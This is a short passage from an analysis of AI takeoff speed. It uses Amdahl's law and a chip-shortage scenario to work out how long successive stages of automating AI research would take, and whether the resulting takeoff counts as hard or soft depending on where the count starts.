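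In other scenarios, the takeoff would get the same label from either starting point. If a chip shortage held research to three times the old speed, the last stage would take two years, and the takeoff would be soft even when counted from full automation. It is more difficult for a takeoff to be hard when counted from the earlier starting point, because Amdahl's law limits research in the first stage to twice the old speed. That stage would take at least 14 months, however good the AI was at its part. For the takeoff to take less than a year from that point, AI would have to need much less progress to go from doing a fifth of the work to doing half of it, or the tasks would have to be easy to substitute for one another.
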